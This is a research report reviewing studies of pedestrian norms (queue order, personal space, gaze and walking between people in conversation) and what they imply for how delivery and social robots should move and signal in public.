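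The large effect of a second intruder should be treated with some caution. Brintzenhofe (2023), in *Investigating Human Interaction through Mathematical Analysis*, found from Milgram's archived papers that the one-intruder and two-intruder conditions took place in rather different queues. The students tried a single intruder without buffers in 22 lines at eight locations. Of the 23 lines with two intruders and no buffers, 18 were at the ticket counters of Grand Central Terminal, where people had trains to catch. Those lines also tended to be longer. At least five people stood behind the gap in 17 of them, while only one person did in eight of the 22 single-intruder lines. Brintzenhofe attributes the higher rate of objections to the second intruder, the location and the number of people behind the gap.

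An experiment by Bernd Schmitt and colleagues (1992), which Brintzenhofe also describes, helps separate these causes because all 120 trials took place at Grand Central. When a stranger cut in front of the last person in line, that person objected 37% of the time. When two of the researchers' helpers had joined behind that person, the rate rose to 60%. Perhaps people feel they should object on behalf of others who will also lose a place. When the intruder acted like a friend of somebody already in line, the two rates were 10% and 13%, although the delay was the same.

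Fans of the rock band U2, by contrast, expected to be just as upset by someone pushing into the queue behind them as by someone pushing in ahead, even though an intruder behind would not set them back. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, surveyed people who were waiting overnight for places near the stage. Jarrett (2008), in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*, reports that they surveyed 238 fans in Philadelphia and 206 in Atlanta. The fans read descriptions of people pushing in and said how they would react. Committed fans and people who had waited longer expected to react more strongly.

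Both results can be right, because Milgram counted what people did while the U2 survey asked how they would feel. Someone may be annoyed by an intruder six places away and leave the objection to somebody closer. The fans had also queued overnight and had good reason to protect the queue, since disorder anywhere in it might have cost them their places. But answers to imagined scenarios are poor predictors of what people do, and many of those fans would probably have said nothing.

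First come, first served is a strong default in the places that researchers have studied, but local arrangements can override it. Krawczyk and colleagues summarise Leon Mann's 1969 study of about 10,000 people who queued for tickets at the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where groups organised shifts and one person could hold up to four places. Among those near the front, 39% belonged to such a group. Allon and Hanany (2012), in *Cutting in Lines*, add that people in airport security queues may ask to go ahead if they are about to miss a flight, and that a paediatrician in Haifa put up a sign asking patients to let urgent cases through. A request to go ahead would meet with hostility in a line for rationed goods.

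### Space around people and conversations

Nancy Felipe and Robert Sommer (1966) tested what people do when a stranger sits much too close. In a psychiatric hospital, Sommer sat about six inches from men sitting alone on benches, and followed them if they moved away. Within two minutes, 36% of the men had left, compared with none of the patients he watched from a distance. In a university library, a woman sat right beside female students who had empty seats all around them. After half an hour, 70% of the students had left, compared with 13% of those nobody had approached. Many turned away or built a barrier of books before they left, but only one of about eighty asked her to move.

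These effects are large, but the breach was extreme and lasted a long time. The experiments show that people protect the space around them, mostly by moving away. They don't show what distance is acceptable in a busy corridor, where strangers stand a few inches apart without taking offence.

R. Barry Ruback and Daniel Juieng (1997) timed 200 drivers leaving parking spaces at a shopping centre near Atlanta to study how people treat a territory they are about to give up. Drivers took about 32 seconds when nobody was waiting and about 39 seconds when another car was waiting for the space. In a second study, drivers took longer still if the waiting driver honked. Ruback and Juieng interpreted the delay as territorial defence. Some of it could be caution, because a driver reversing near another car has more to watch, but caution explains the effect of the horn less well. Pressing a person who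 seems to be in the way may make them slower to move.

The best evidence on the space between people in conversation comes from *Invisible walls* (Terwilliger, Di Silvestri and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 4,911 pedestrians on a university campus in San Diego. The experiments reversed the breaching method. Actors stood still in a busy path, and passers-by decided whether to commit the breach by walking between them.

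In the first experiment, two actors stood five or ten feet apart (1.5 or 3 metres). They looked at each other or at their phones, and they talked or stayed silent. Terwilliger and colleagues report the results as odds, the number of people who walked between the actors divided by the number who went around. If 50 people in 100 walk between them, the odds are one to one, and cutting those odds to a third would leave 25 in 100. The odds of walking between the actors fell to about a third of their value when the actors looked at each other, to half when they talked, and to about a seventeenth when they stood five feet apart instead of ten. Talking made no further difference if the actors were looking at each other.

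A second experiment varied the direction in which the actors faced. The odds of pedestrians walking between them were about 34 times lower when they stood face to face than when they stood back to back. Pedestrians using a phone had twice the odds of walking through, presumably because they missed the cues. Another experiment put one actor in front of an information sign. When the actors were looking at their phones, people were more willing to walk between an actor and the sign than between two actors. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the actors were looking at the sign or at each other. This is good support for Goffman's idea of use space.

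People might avoid a five-foot gap simply because it is narrow and hard to get through. To test this, Terwilliger and colleagues sent 99 students on an errand. Their way back led through an outdoor hallway, and the entrance had two chairs, two women or nothing across it. All 22 students who came to the chairs walked between them, but only 6 of the 51 who came to the women did.

But the norm weakened once somebody had broken it. If another pedestrian had walked between the actors in the previous five seconds, the odds that the next person would do so were almost three times as high, even after the researchers controlled for crowding. In one case, 22 people in a row walked around two silent actors. Then a group of three walked between them, and 12 of the next 19 people did the same.

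### Which norms hold, and what silence means

The norm against walking through a conversation has the strongest support of those tested so far. The samples are large, and the chairs rule out the most obvious alternative explanation. Pedestrians respond to distance, facing direction and gaze, which an engineer could try to measure. The main weakness is that the work comes from a single American campus, so the exact distances may not hold elsewhere.

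Queue order is nearly as well supported, but a requirement would have to allow for friends, urgent cases and any arrangements people in the queue have made among themselves. The rule against staring is also well supported. Its time limit is less certain, because Arminen and Heino chose about one second as the start of a clear stare and did not ask anyone how long a look must last before it feels rude. Little evidence supports a requirement to acknowledge every passer-by. There is better evidence for acknowledging people in a lift or face to face, where looking past someone is conspicuous.

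For all of these norms, the number of complaints is a bad measure of how many people mind. Nobody objected in nearly half of the lines with a single intruder, and almost none of the library students spoke up before they left. PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* summarises several reasons Milgram offered for this. People in a line all face the same way and can't easily act as a group. A person who leaves the line to confront an intruder may lose their own place, and a quarrel could delay everybody. None of these reasons implies that people find the intrusion acceptable.

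Silence doesn't show whether people mind when a stranger joins a friend in line. Many probably stay quiet because they consider it reasonable. To tell tolerance from agreement, researchers need evidence other than objections, such as how many people leave, step aside or change their route, or what they say when asked afterwards. Likewise, a company that has received no complaints about a machine in a public place has learned very little about whether it is welcome, particularly if the people it inconveniences don't know whom to complain to.

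## Why a norm among people might bind a robot

A robot doesn't have to follow a norm just because people do, even a familiar one such as walking around a conversation or not jumping a queue. People also greet their neighbours and ask after their children, but few would want a floor scrubber to do either. Anyone who turns a norm into a requirement needs a reason why it should apply to a machine. A machine can't have obligations, so in practice the requirement falls on the people who build and run it.

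This report proposes dividing the possible grounds for such a requirement into three: expectation, protection and coordination. Expectation means that people hold the robot to the norm. Protection means that a breach harms someone's passage, place or standing, whatever they take the robot to be. Coordination means that the norm provides signals people need to predict where the robot will go.

### What would support each ground

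If passers-by think a robot that pushes into a queue is rude, its operator has a reason to stop it even if nobody loses any time. To show that people expect robots to keep the norm, researchers would have to find that they object to the robot more than to a trolley left in the same spot. People may expect this of robots without keeping the same norm towards them. For example, someone may stare at a robot for a minute and still resent one that seems to stare back. The operator loses this reason if people don't care whether robots keep the norm, or if they stop caring once they have met a few.

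Manufacturers also influence what people expect of robots. In ISPR's *MASA presence* (2026), a repost of an article on why people are fond of delivery robots, the media scholar Kwan Min Lee explains that the robots are deliberately small, rounded and childlike in manner, which makes them look harmless and even in need of protection. A company that gives its robot a face and a name encourages people to expect manners from it, and could probably lower those expectations by removing the face and name.

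To test whether the norm rests on protecting people, researchers could compare a robot with a plain cart of the same size and speed. If people lose as many seconds, turns and conversations to the cart as to the robot, the harm doesn't depend on what they take the robot to be. If the harm mostly disappears with the cart, the norm rests on what people expect of the robot. Harm to a person's standing is harder to measure than delay. A robot that beeps at a slow walker until she moves aside makes her look like an obstacle in front of everyone, even if nobody thinks the robot has an opinion of her.

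Rueben and Smart (2016), in *Privacy in Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that robots can violate personal space, territory and solitude only if people attribute human characteristics to them. This is plausible for the unease people feel when a stranger stands too close. It is less plausible for territory in Goffman's sense, which includes turns and use space, the space a person needs for what they are doing. For example, a box left between a visitor and a painting blocks the view even if the visitor attributes no human characteristics to it.

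Coggins (2023), in *Called Back Onstage*, takes a different view of solitude, based on Goffman's comparison of social life to theatre, in which people play characters such as "customer" for an audience and need time offstage. Coggins argues that a robot that invites people to interact calls them back onstage, whether or not they believe it has a mind. This is a privacy problem at home, but Coggins thinks that in a shop or a street a robot is arguably no more disruptive than a human doing the same. The robot may be more disruptive, though, because it can address every passer-by all day, whereas a human greeter gets tired and can see who wants to be left alone.

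Of the reasons for holding a robot to a human norm, coordination is the easiest to test. Researchers can measure whether people predict a robot's path better or hesitate less when they see it signal a change of course, for example by turning its body first. If people don't notice the signal, coordination is no reason for the robot to use it. If an indicator light works equally well, the robot must still be predictable but doesn't need to imitate a pedestrian.

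The norms described so far rest on different grounds. Keeping out of the space between two people who are talking rests mostly on protection. Any requirement to glance at an oncoming stranger would have to rest on expectation or coordination, because the stranger loses neither time nor room if a robot doesn't glance.

### A social actor

What people expect of a robot depends heavily on what they take it to be, and researchers disagree about what that is. In the best-known account, *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people respond to computers and television as they do to real people and places. They denied that this was a rare mistake that education could correct, writing that "thinking will not make it go away". Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) summarise the explanation in *Building a Stronger CASA*, which is that human brains evolved no mechanism for automatically telling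 a representation from the real thing. CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the version of the idea that deals with computers.

In one of the original experiments, people rated a computer more favourably when the computer asked for the rating than when they gave it on paper. Another, which Rueben and Smart describe, used pictures of faces instead of people, and larger pictures had the same effects as people who stood closer. If this carries over to robots, passers-by should want about as much distance from a robot as from a stranger.

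The hypothesis covers only objects that give enough social cues and that people see as the source of a message rather than a channel for it. Gambino and colleagues say that nobody can set a universal threshold for "enough", though a stapler with googly eyes would not meet it. A delivery robot with two eyes on a screen and a recorded voice is somewhere between the stapler and a humanoid. The hypothesis therefore makes no clear prediction about many of the robots now on pavements.

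The evidence has also weakened. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) pointed out that many of the studies had no human control group, so they couldn't directly compare how people treat a computer with how they treat a person. In 2023, Heyselaar repeated one of the original experiments with desktop computers and did not find the effect. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* recounts this failure and Heyselaar's explanation that the effect is short-lived and applies only to emerging technologies. The same paper argues that the effect should still hold for chatbots, which are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer.

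If this reply is right, the hypothesis also holds for public robots, but only while they are new to people. People on a campus that has had delivery robots for years should then already respond to them less socially than people in a city where the robots arrived last month. A requirement based on such responses would need regular review.

Gambino and colleagues offer another explanation for the failures. People may have learned separate scripts for dealing with machines, and may follow them as automatically as the ones they use with people. A script is a familiar sequence of actions, such as the one for ordering a drink. Lombard and Xu propose giving more weight to the person, the context and the quality of the cues. Both revisions fit the mixed results better, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on weak cues or experienced participants.

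People may also be unable to see what a robot could want. *One size fits all?* (Nientimp, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people leave a choice for a robot, for instance by taking one of two blue pens instead of the only black one. Thirty-two people who kept a small robot at home for three days showed no such consideration. Other participants rated the objects in the standard test as far less useful to robots than to humans. With objects such as routers and USB sticks, 200 new participants made considerate choices more often than people in an earlier study. The comparison is only suggestive, since both the people and the objects differed, but it raises the possibility that passers-by crowd a robot because they can't see what it would do with more room. They could still treat it socially in other ways.

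### A depiction

*Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) begins with an encounter that the social-actor hypothesis explains poorly. A robot called Smooth brings water to three Danes. One of them, Beth, takes a glass and answers the robot's "Cheers!" with her own. She then talks to her companions in Danish, a language the robot hasn't used, which would be impolite in front of a person. One companion has already walked around the robot to see what it is carrying.

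Clark and Fischer propose that people treat such a robot as they would a puppet. In their account, people perceive a machine, see it as a prop that depicts a character, and pretend to interact with that character. In an earlier experiment, 90 children and teenagers met the humanoid robot Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said it had feelings and 89% said a person could sell it. These answers are compatible if the first was about the character and the second was about the machine.

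People can also decline to pretend. Clark and Fischer report that 97% of Robovie's visitors returned its greeting, compared with 78% of the people Smooth greeted in the lobby of a Danish concert hall and 40% of those a robotic wheelchair greeted in a laboratory. They conclude that people don't return a robot's greeting automatically. However, the robots, settings and ages differed so much that the figures can't show how much of the variation came from people's willingness to play along.

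In the reply *Virtual and real*, Reeves (2023) accepts that people interpret robots as depictions but adds that they also respond before they have time to interpret them. A cinema audience may sweat at a dinosaur and then remember it is only a film. Reeves thinks people switch between these two experiences and that neither explains the other. This matters on a pavement, where an encounter may end before anyone has thought about what the robot depicts.

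Malle and Zhao (2023), in *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, object that Clark and Fischer mix a philosophical claim, that robots are depictions, with a psychological one, that people think of them as depictions. Only the psychological claim bears on what people expect of a robot. It is also unclear which robots the account covers, since a plain box on wheels may not depict anyone.

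Clark and Fischer's account includes the company behind the robot. They compare a robot to a bakery server: a customer whom the server insults may blame the server but hold the bakery responsible. Similarly, a person who sees a robot push into a queue might consider its operator rude without believing that the robot itself can be rude.

### A thing, a nonperson or a vehicle

Some researchers doubt that a robot has a settled status. In *Social Robots*, Alač (2016) studied an educational robot and found that people treated it as a thing and a social agent at once, in how they touched it and arranged themselves around it. In *When a robot is social*, Alač, Movellan and Tanaka (2011) argued that a robot's design features do not fully explain its social character.

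A robot's status can also change within seconds. In *Robots as addressable non-persons*, Muhle (2024) analysed a video of two museum visitors meeting Nadine, a lifelike humanoid. Nadine waved at a man as he came in, and he smiled and nodded. Then the robot froze, and he stopped smiling and read the sign on its desk. When it moved again and met his companion's gaze, she asked how old it was without greeting it. The robot said it looked thirty, and the man told it that it looked fifty.

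Muhle concludes that the visitors treated Nadine as an "addressable non-person". They expected it to understand and answer them, as a person would, but felt no need to spare its feelings. Muhle adapts the term from Goffman, whose examples of nonpersons included children, mental patients and servants, according to MDWiki's *Nonperson treatment*. Servants also had to act as if they were absent. People could similarly hold a robot to norms that they don't observe toward it. Muhle's analysis covers only 33 seconds of one encounter, but visitors also skipped the greeting in about 40% of cases in the wider collection.

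People might also see a delivery robot as a small vehicle, close to what Goffman called a vehicular unit. They would then judge it as they judge a van or a mobility scooter, by whether it keeps its course and leaves enough room. Goffman's writing can't settle whether this is right. Lindemann and Matsuzaki (2014) include him among the theorists who count only human beings as social actors. Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not "electric" (characters)*, disputes philosophers' use of his work to support friendship with robots.

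Most of this research is about conversations with robots rather than passing them in the street, so the predictions in the table are inferences from the accounts.

| People take the robot to be | Glances | Queues | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| A social actor | They glance and look away, and dislike it if the robot stares | They respect its place and object if it pushes in | They keep about the distance they keep from a stranger |
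| A depiction | Those who play along return its look, while others inspect the machine | They treat its place as belonging to whoever sent it | They give the character room while playing along, but may handle the machine |
| A thing and an agent, in changing proportions | They look at it differently once it responds or freezes | They respect its place while it moves up, and pass it if it stalls | They give it room while it moves and lean on it when it stops |
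| A nonperson | They stare or look through it, but object if it stares | They go ahead of it, but object if it goes ahead of them | They come close, but expect it to keep back |
| A vehicle | They look for as long as they need to judge its path | They see an obstruction rather than a customer | They allow for its width and stopping distance |

To tell these accounts apart, researchers need to observe both how people treat the robot and how they respond when it breaks a norm. Someone who walks in front of a waiting robot might regard it as a vehicle or as a nonperson. If they also complain when the robot moves in front of them, seeing it as an obstruction doesn't fully explain their behavior. Different accounts may fit different robots, so a maker of wheeled, box-shaped robots may learn very little from an experiment with a humanoid.

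### From what people do to what machines ought to do

An objection to all three grounds is that a description of human behaviour can't establish what machines ought to do. Goffman's warning about compliance also applies, since people may follow a norm out of habit or fear.

The objection is correct about behaviour alone, but protection, coordination and expectation can each add a reason for a robot to follow the norm. Protection matters because people have a claim to walk, wait and talk in public without a company's machine making this harder. Observing how people follow the norm then shows where that claim applies, for example in the gap between two people who are facing each other. Coordination matters because people who can't predict a moving machine may get hurt or have to stop. Expectation needs more support, because people can expect unreasonable things. It is the strongest reason when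 the company has encouraged the expectation, or when disappointing it leaves people worse off.

A norm between two people also balances both people's claims, and a robot has no claim of its own. It needs only enough space to move safely, and its place in a queue matters only because a customer is waiting for the lunch it is carrying. This suggests that a robot should sometimes give way where a person needn't. But a robot that always gave way might get stuck at a busy doorway and obstruct everyone for ten minutes. The human norm is a reasonable starting point for a requirement, but designers may have to make it stricter or looser.

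### Norms that leave people out

A robot that copies how people behave may also copy whom they exclude. Goffman's list of people whom others treated as absent included Black people. If engineers trained a robot on recordings of pedestrians, it could learn to give some people less room than others without anyone intending it.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by writing down what the norm protects and applying it to everyone. A rule that the robot must go around any two people in conversation covers two homeless men on a kerb as well as two lawyers in a lobby, and a tester can check both cases. This works only for differences the tester has thought of. Two wheelchair users may talk at a distance or an angle that the rule's author never considered, and a blind pedestrian can't use a signal that consists of a look.

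The objection most weakens expectation as a reason for binding robots to a norm. Shop owners may expect a security robot to move rough sleepers out of doorways, but that gives no good reason to build a robot that does so. Complaints and surveys can't settle such a case because they show what people expect but not whose expectations should count.

### New conventions instead of imitation

Roads have a written code, so drivers don't need to exchange glances the way pedestrians do. Robots might similarly do better with conventions of their own, such as a lit arrow before a turn or a fixed rule that they always stop for people. A robot can follow explicit rules like these without resembling a person. Gambino and colleagues suggest that people develop separate scripts for machines, which gives some reason to think the public would learn these conventions.

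Pedestrians don't have to study a code and pass a test as drivers do, so a bystander who meets a robot for the first time can't know what a purple light means. Designers can reduce this problem by using signals that people already understand, such as indicators and brake lights, which may suit a box-shaped robot on wheels better than a pair of eyes.

The objection is largely right about coordination, because people need to be able to tell what the robot will do, and imitation is only one way to achieve this. It is much weaker on protection, because a robot that flashes an arrow and then drives between two people talking still interrupts them. New rules also have to divide space between people and machines, and can do so badly. A marked robot lane, for example, would make the machines easier to predict but would take part of the pavement away from pedestrians.

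### Averted eyes and running cameras

Civil inattention raises a problem of honesty that queues and passing don't. When a tram passenger turns away from a neighbour's letter, he shows that he isn't reading it, and he can no longer see it to read. A robot can turn the eyes on its screen away from someone while its cameras keep recording that person, which gives the false impression that it has stopped watching.

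In Clark and Fischer's terms, the character looks away while the machine keeps filming. Carroll (2023) observes in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy* that social robots conflate the character with the prop. A passer-by who does the same will wrongly conclude that the cameras have stopped filming. Rueben and Smart hold that an honest robot doesn't try to deceive people, even through its appearance, and that its outward expression should match its internal state. The averted eyes fail both standards if people take them to mean that the robot has stopped watching.

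One reply is that people also pretend not to notice. The tram passenger who studies the list of stops may hear every word of the argument beside her. But she will forget most of it and can't play it to anyone else afterwards, so the pretence is more serious in a robot that makes recordings.

Designers could instead use the eyes only to show where the robot is heading, without assuring people of anything about its cameras. Passers-by might still infer such an assurance, so researchers would have to ask them what they thought the robot had stopped doing.

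A better answer is to make the restraint real. A robot can't stop sensing the people around it, because it has to avoid hitting them, but its operator can limit which images it keeps, how long it keeps them and who can view them, including remote operators. A robot with no eyes that deletes its images within seconds would protect a passer-by's privacy better than one that looks away but keeps everything. A tester would therefore have to inspect the stored data as well as the movement of the eyes.

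## Experiments with robots on gaze, distance and territory

Someone who says they feel comfortable when a robot stops a metre away may be treating it as a stranger, a vehicle or a piece of moving furniture. Researchers can narrow this down by repeating the encounter with a person in the robot's place. Most experiments omit this comparison because they aim to find out how a robot should move, which only requires comparing two versions of the robot. Such experiments can support a requirement for robots without showing that a norm among people has carried over to robots.

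### Eyes and heads as turn signals

Pedestrians often look where they are about to go, which helps others to avoid them. Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Using Human-Inspired Signals to Disambiguate Navigational Intentions*, tested this with people before trying it on a robot. Two researchers walked straight toward oncoming pedestrians in a university hallway in Texas. They looked in the direction they were about to take, in the opposite direction or down at a phone. A third researcher watched 220 encounters and recorded a conflict if the researcher and the pedestrian bumped into each other, brushed against each other or had to shift sideways at the last moment.

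Conflicts occurred in 25% of encounters when the researcher looked where she was going, 28% when she looked at the phone, and 48% when she looked the other way. A misleading look therefore caused trouble, although looking at the phone made little difference. However, the observer knew what the experiment was about and had to judge what counted as a conflict. The phone result fits the Helsinki street experiment, in which a missing glance caused no trouble.

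The second experiment used a wheeled robot with an animated head on a screen. Each participant walked toward it once, along a purpose-built hallway 1.85 metres wide. At a distance of four metres, the robot signalled that it was about to move to its left, either by turning the head or by flashing a strip of lights. It began to turn at 2.75 metres, which left people too little time to react to the movement itself. Americans usually keep to the right, so the robot was heading for the side most of them would choose. In an earlier pilot without a signal, every encounter ended in a conflict, meaning that the person and the robot came within a metre of each other.

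All 11 people who saw the lights came into conflict with the robot, compared with 8 of the 16 who saw the head. The difference is large, but the sample is small. Hart and colleagues also removed the screen when they tested the lights, so the head may have done better partly because a large screen is easier to notice. They did not test a human walker in the same hallway, so we can't tell from this result whether a robot's head works as well as a person's.

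In earlier work on the same robot, people understood the lights after watching the robot use them once. Hart and colleagues consider this a weakness, because the robot would have to recognise each newcomer and find a chance to demonstrate the lights. This weakness matters a lot in a shopping street full of people seeing the robot for the first time. On a campus where students pass the same robots every day, lights might soon work as well as a head.

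*Gaze-Cues of Humans and Robots on Pedestrian Ways* (Jakobowsky, Abrams and Rosenthal-von der Pütten, 2023) compared responses to robots and a human. In five-second online videos, a woman, the humanoid robot Pepper or a six-wheeled delivery robot with eyes on a tablet came toward the camera. The eyes looked straight ahead or moved to one side, and viewers pressed a key to show which way they would step. The researchers recruited 92 people through a German university course and analysed the answers of 79. When the figure looked to its own left, viewers chose their own left 59% of the time, compared with 45% when it looked straight ahead. This response is helpful because two people who face each other and both step to their own left will pass without colliding.

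A look to the right made no difference, possibly because people in Germany tend to step right anyway. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment in countries that drive on the left, recruiting 176 people and analysing data from 128. This time, looks in both directions had an effect. Viewers stepped right in 31% of trials when the eyes moved left, 37% when they looked straight ahead and 44% when they moved right.

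Jakobowsky and colleagues conclude that gaze cues work regardless of the robot's shape, but their analysis supports this only weakly. They tested whether viewers chose one side more often with one figure than with another, not whether each figure's eyes had the same influence. In the second experiment, the share of viewers choosing left fell from 73% to 52% as the woman's eyes moved from left to right, and from 68% to 54% for the delivery robot. For Pepper it fell only from 66% to 63%. Pepper's real eyes can't move, so the researchers edited moving ones into the video, and viewers may not have found them convincing. Viewers also responded by pressing a key, which is easier than changing course in front of a moving machine.

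Eye contact alone seems to be less useful than a look to one side. In a virtual-reality experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2018), computer-generated walkers looked participants in the eye as their paths crossed. According to *Unclogging Our Arteries* (2019), an earlier version of Hart and colleagues' paper, the eye contact did not significantly help participants sort out their paths. This makes sense, because eye contact does not show where a walker is going.

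A robot's eyes can therefore help people coordinate with it, but they are not necessarily the best signal. Neither Hart nor Jakobowsky compared them with an arrow. In an online study that Jakobowsky and colleagues review, people preferred arrows projected on the ground to flashing lights. Pointing may also work better than looking, though most delivery robots have no arms. In corridor experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022), a robot that pointed toward the lane it planned to use appeared to convey its intention more effectively than one that looked at the person and then at the lane.

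### A glance and a look away

In civil inattention, people glance briefly at each other and then look away, which does more than signal a direction. *Robot Gaze During Autonomous Navigation and its Effect on Social Presence* (He, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment with a robot. The researchers used Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm and a head that turns. In some trials it looked at the person for 0.2 or 0.53 seconds as they passed, then looked ahead again. In others it looked straight ahead throughout or at the floor along its planned path.

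Thirty-six people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, met the robot in a real corridor. It passed them, turned into a room ahead of them or came out of a room so that they had to give way. They then rated statements such as "You were noticed by the robot." Another 233 people watched simulated videos of the same encounters online.

In the corridor, both lengths of glance made people feel more noticed and safer than the other two behaviours. Participants found the glances more natural only when the robot came out of a room, where they had the least warning of it. The online results were less favourable, and when the robot and the person simply passed in the hallway, viewers rated the longer glance as less safe and less natural than no glance. He and colleagues suggest that a robot should look at a person when one of the two has to give way, and that a glance may otherwise be a distraction. They report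 significance tests without standardised effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how large the glance's effect is.

Participants disagreed about how long the robot should look. Some felt that the longer glance was like glaring, while others thought the shorter one looked like a glitch. The robot that looked at the floor where it was heading struck some of them as "rude" or "depressed". These comments suggest that people readily judge a robot's gaze by human standards, at least when the robot has a head and they have agreed to rate it.

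Even so, the experiment mostly tested the glance, which is the first half of civil inattention. The robot never kept staring, so the results can't show that looking away made any difference. The glance may also help mainly by showing people that the robot has detected them and probably won't hit them, rather than by being courteous. A small light that came on when the robot detected someone might reassure them just as well. To separate courtesy from reassurance, researchers would need to compare the glance with such a light and with a glance from a human walker. They would also need to record where participants looked, since civil inattention applies to both parties.

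Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether the glance has an effect. He and colleagues describe two that used very similar head movements. Wiltshire and colleagues (2013) found that the robot's gaze did not increase people's sense of it as a social presence, whereas Khambhaita and colleagues found that it did. The robots looked at different moments and in different situations, which may explain the different results.

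In *Towards Civil Inattention through Gaze for Social Robot Navigation Scenarios*, Garcia, Gallo and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct test but have not yet collected data. Their robot would look at a bystander, wait for the bystander to look back and then turn its gaze to its route. If the bystander didn't look back, it would slow down and leave more room. They plan to compare this robot with one that glances for a fixed time and one that keeps staring. They also plan to compare encounters between people with encounters between people and robots.

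If half of all passers-by don't look at an oncoming stranger, as the street experiments suggest, a robot designed to wait for them to look will often keep looking at them. Garcia and colleagues expect this to do little harm because the robot would typically look for only a few seconds. But Arminen and Heino counted a look of about one second as the start of a clear stare. The proposed robot could therefore break the norm most often with people who are minding their own business. Limiting how long the robot looks would solve this, and it could still slow down for anyone who hadn't noticed it.

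It is uncertain whether a passing robot's stare can make people uncomfortable. Some indirect evidence comes from conversation, where people wearing eye-tracking glasses looked away more when a robot never looked away than when it sometimes did. But conversation is focused interaction, in which both sides have reasons to look at each other, and its rules for gaze differ from those on a pavement.

Some designers want robots to invite conversation, the opposite of civil inattention. For *Friendly Patrolling*, Hayashi, Shiomi and colleagues (2011) studied how people such as security guards silently encourage the public to talk to them. They programmed the humanoid Robovie to imitate this behavior, which included slowing down and looking at people, and it worked as intended in a test with 39 participants in a shopping mall. A delivery robot programmed to slow down and look at every pedestrian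 as a courtesy may therefore seem to be inviting a chat.

### How close a robot may come

Research on distance between people and robots usually starts from the work of the anthropologist Edward Hall, who in 1966 divided the space around a person into four zones. The intimate zone extends to about 45 centimetres and the personal zone to 1.2 metres. The social zone, where most conversations with acquaintances and strangers take place, extends to about 3.5 metres, and the public zone lies beyond it. Hall based the zones on observations and interviews, and acknowledged that the distances depend heavily on culture and the individual. The zones describe distances during interactions, so they provide little information about two strangers passing in a corridor.

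Distance also depends on where people look and which way they face. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Proxemics* describes equilibrium theory, according to which distance, gaze and body direction offset one another. In a crowded lift, for example, looking away makes up for some of the closeness.

Jonathan Mumm and Bilge Mutlu (2011) tested in a laboratory whether the gaze of Wakamaru, a humanoid robot, affects how far away people stay. They made the robot likeable or unlikeable and had it either look at participants or look away. People who disliked the robot kept further away when it looked at them, as equilibrium theory predicts. People who liked it kept about the same distance either way. A robot's gaze can therefore affect how much room people want, but Mumm and Mutlu did not test a human in the same role, and strangers in public may not have formed an opinion of a robot by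 the time it passes them.

In the most useful comparison of robots with people, Sardar and colleagues (2012) had either a robot or a person invade participants' personal space. Participants reacted similarly to both, but more strongly to the robot. The hypothesis that people treat machines as social actors explains the similarity better than it explains the stronger reaction to the robot. People may also step back because the machine seems dangerous, as they would from a reversing van. Testing a plain cart that approached at the same speed would help show how much of the reaction is social.

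Other experiments conflict on whether people want more or less room from a robot than from a person. In studies by Walters and colleagues, about 40% of participants were comfortable with a robot inside Hall's intimate zone, perhaps because they didn't see it as a social being. Torta and colleagues had a small humanoid approach older people and asked them to stop it at a comfortable distance for interaction. The participants stopped it at 1.6 to 1.8 metres, further away than people usually stand from each other. The robots, participants and tasks differed, so neither result gives a distance that applies generally.

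The shape of the space around a person matters as well as its size. In a laboratory in Eindhoven, a Pepper robot drove past 20 people at different distances and on all four sides while they stood still. On a seven-point scale, their average comfort was 5.47 when it passed in front of them and 4.19 when it passed behind. The left and right sides were about equal. When a wheeled transport vehicle passed another 21 people, the difference was smaller, at 5.36 in front and 4.87 behind. Some participants explained that they could hear the robot and feel the floor vibrate but couldn't see where it was going.

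Goffman thought that personal space extends further in front of a person than behind, but these results suggest the opposite. Research on people is also divided. *Advancing a taxonomy for proxemics in robot social navigation* (Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad, 2025) cites some experiments in which people wanted more room in front of them and others in which they wanted more behind. Both findings could hold if people dislike being faced at close range and also dislike not knowing what is behind them. A robot that passes behind someone may cause only the second problem, which a designer could reduce by making the robot audible from further away or by routing it in front of the person.

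The people in Eindhoven had to keep still, with their shoulders facing forward, while a robot passed at 0.35 metres a second. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) reports an experiment in which people walked. Thirty-two volunteers each met a wheeled robot head-on five times in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. The robot travelled at 1.4 metres a second, a normal walking speed, for half the volunteers and at twice that speed for the other half. An operator steered it by remote control, but the volunteers believed it was driving itself.

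In a study by Jafari and colleagues, average comfort on a five-point scale was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. Comfort rose sharply once the robot stayed about half a metre away, then levelled off. Of the six measures of movement, the shortest projected time to collision, meaning the time the person and robot would take to meet if both carried on as they were, correlated most strongly with comfort. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correlations for minimum distance and speed were each only about 0.2. Much of a person's comfort therefore depended on something else. The volunteers were mostly young and trusted robots more than most people do, so half a metre may be too close for many members of the public.

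In a later experiment, *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) similarly found that the main influences on comfort were projected time to collision, smoothness of movement and minimum distance, though minimum distance was not the dominant one. If the only requirement were to keep one metre away, a robot that rushes up and swerves at the last moment could meet it as well as one that moves aside early and slowly.

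It also matters which points the distance is measured between. In Eindhoven, the researchers measured from the centre of the person to the centre of the robot, so at 50 centimetres Pepper passed within a few centimetres of people's shoulders. In *CALM* (2026), a humanoid 1.18 metres tall approached seated people with its hands close to its body or up to 45 centimetres in front of it. Its hands could therefore be in one of Hall's zones while its torso was in another. A distance requirement for humanoids should probably apply to whichever part of the robot is nearest to the person.

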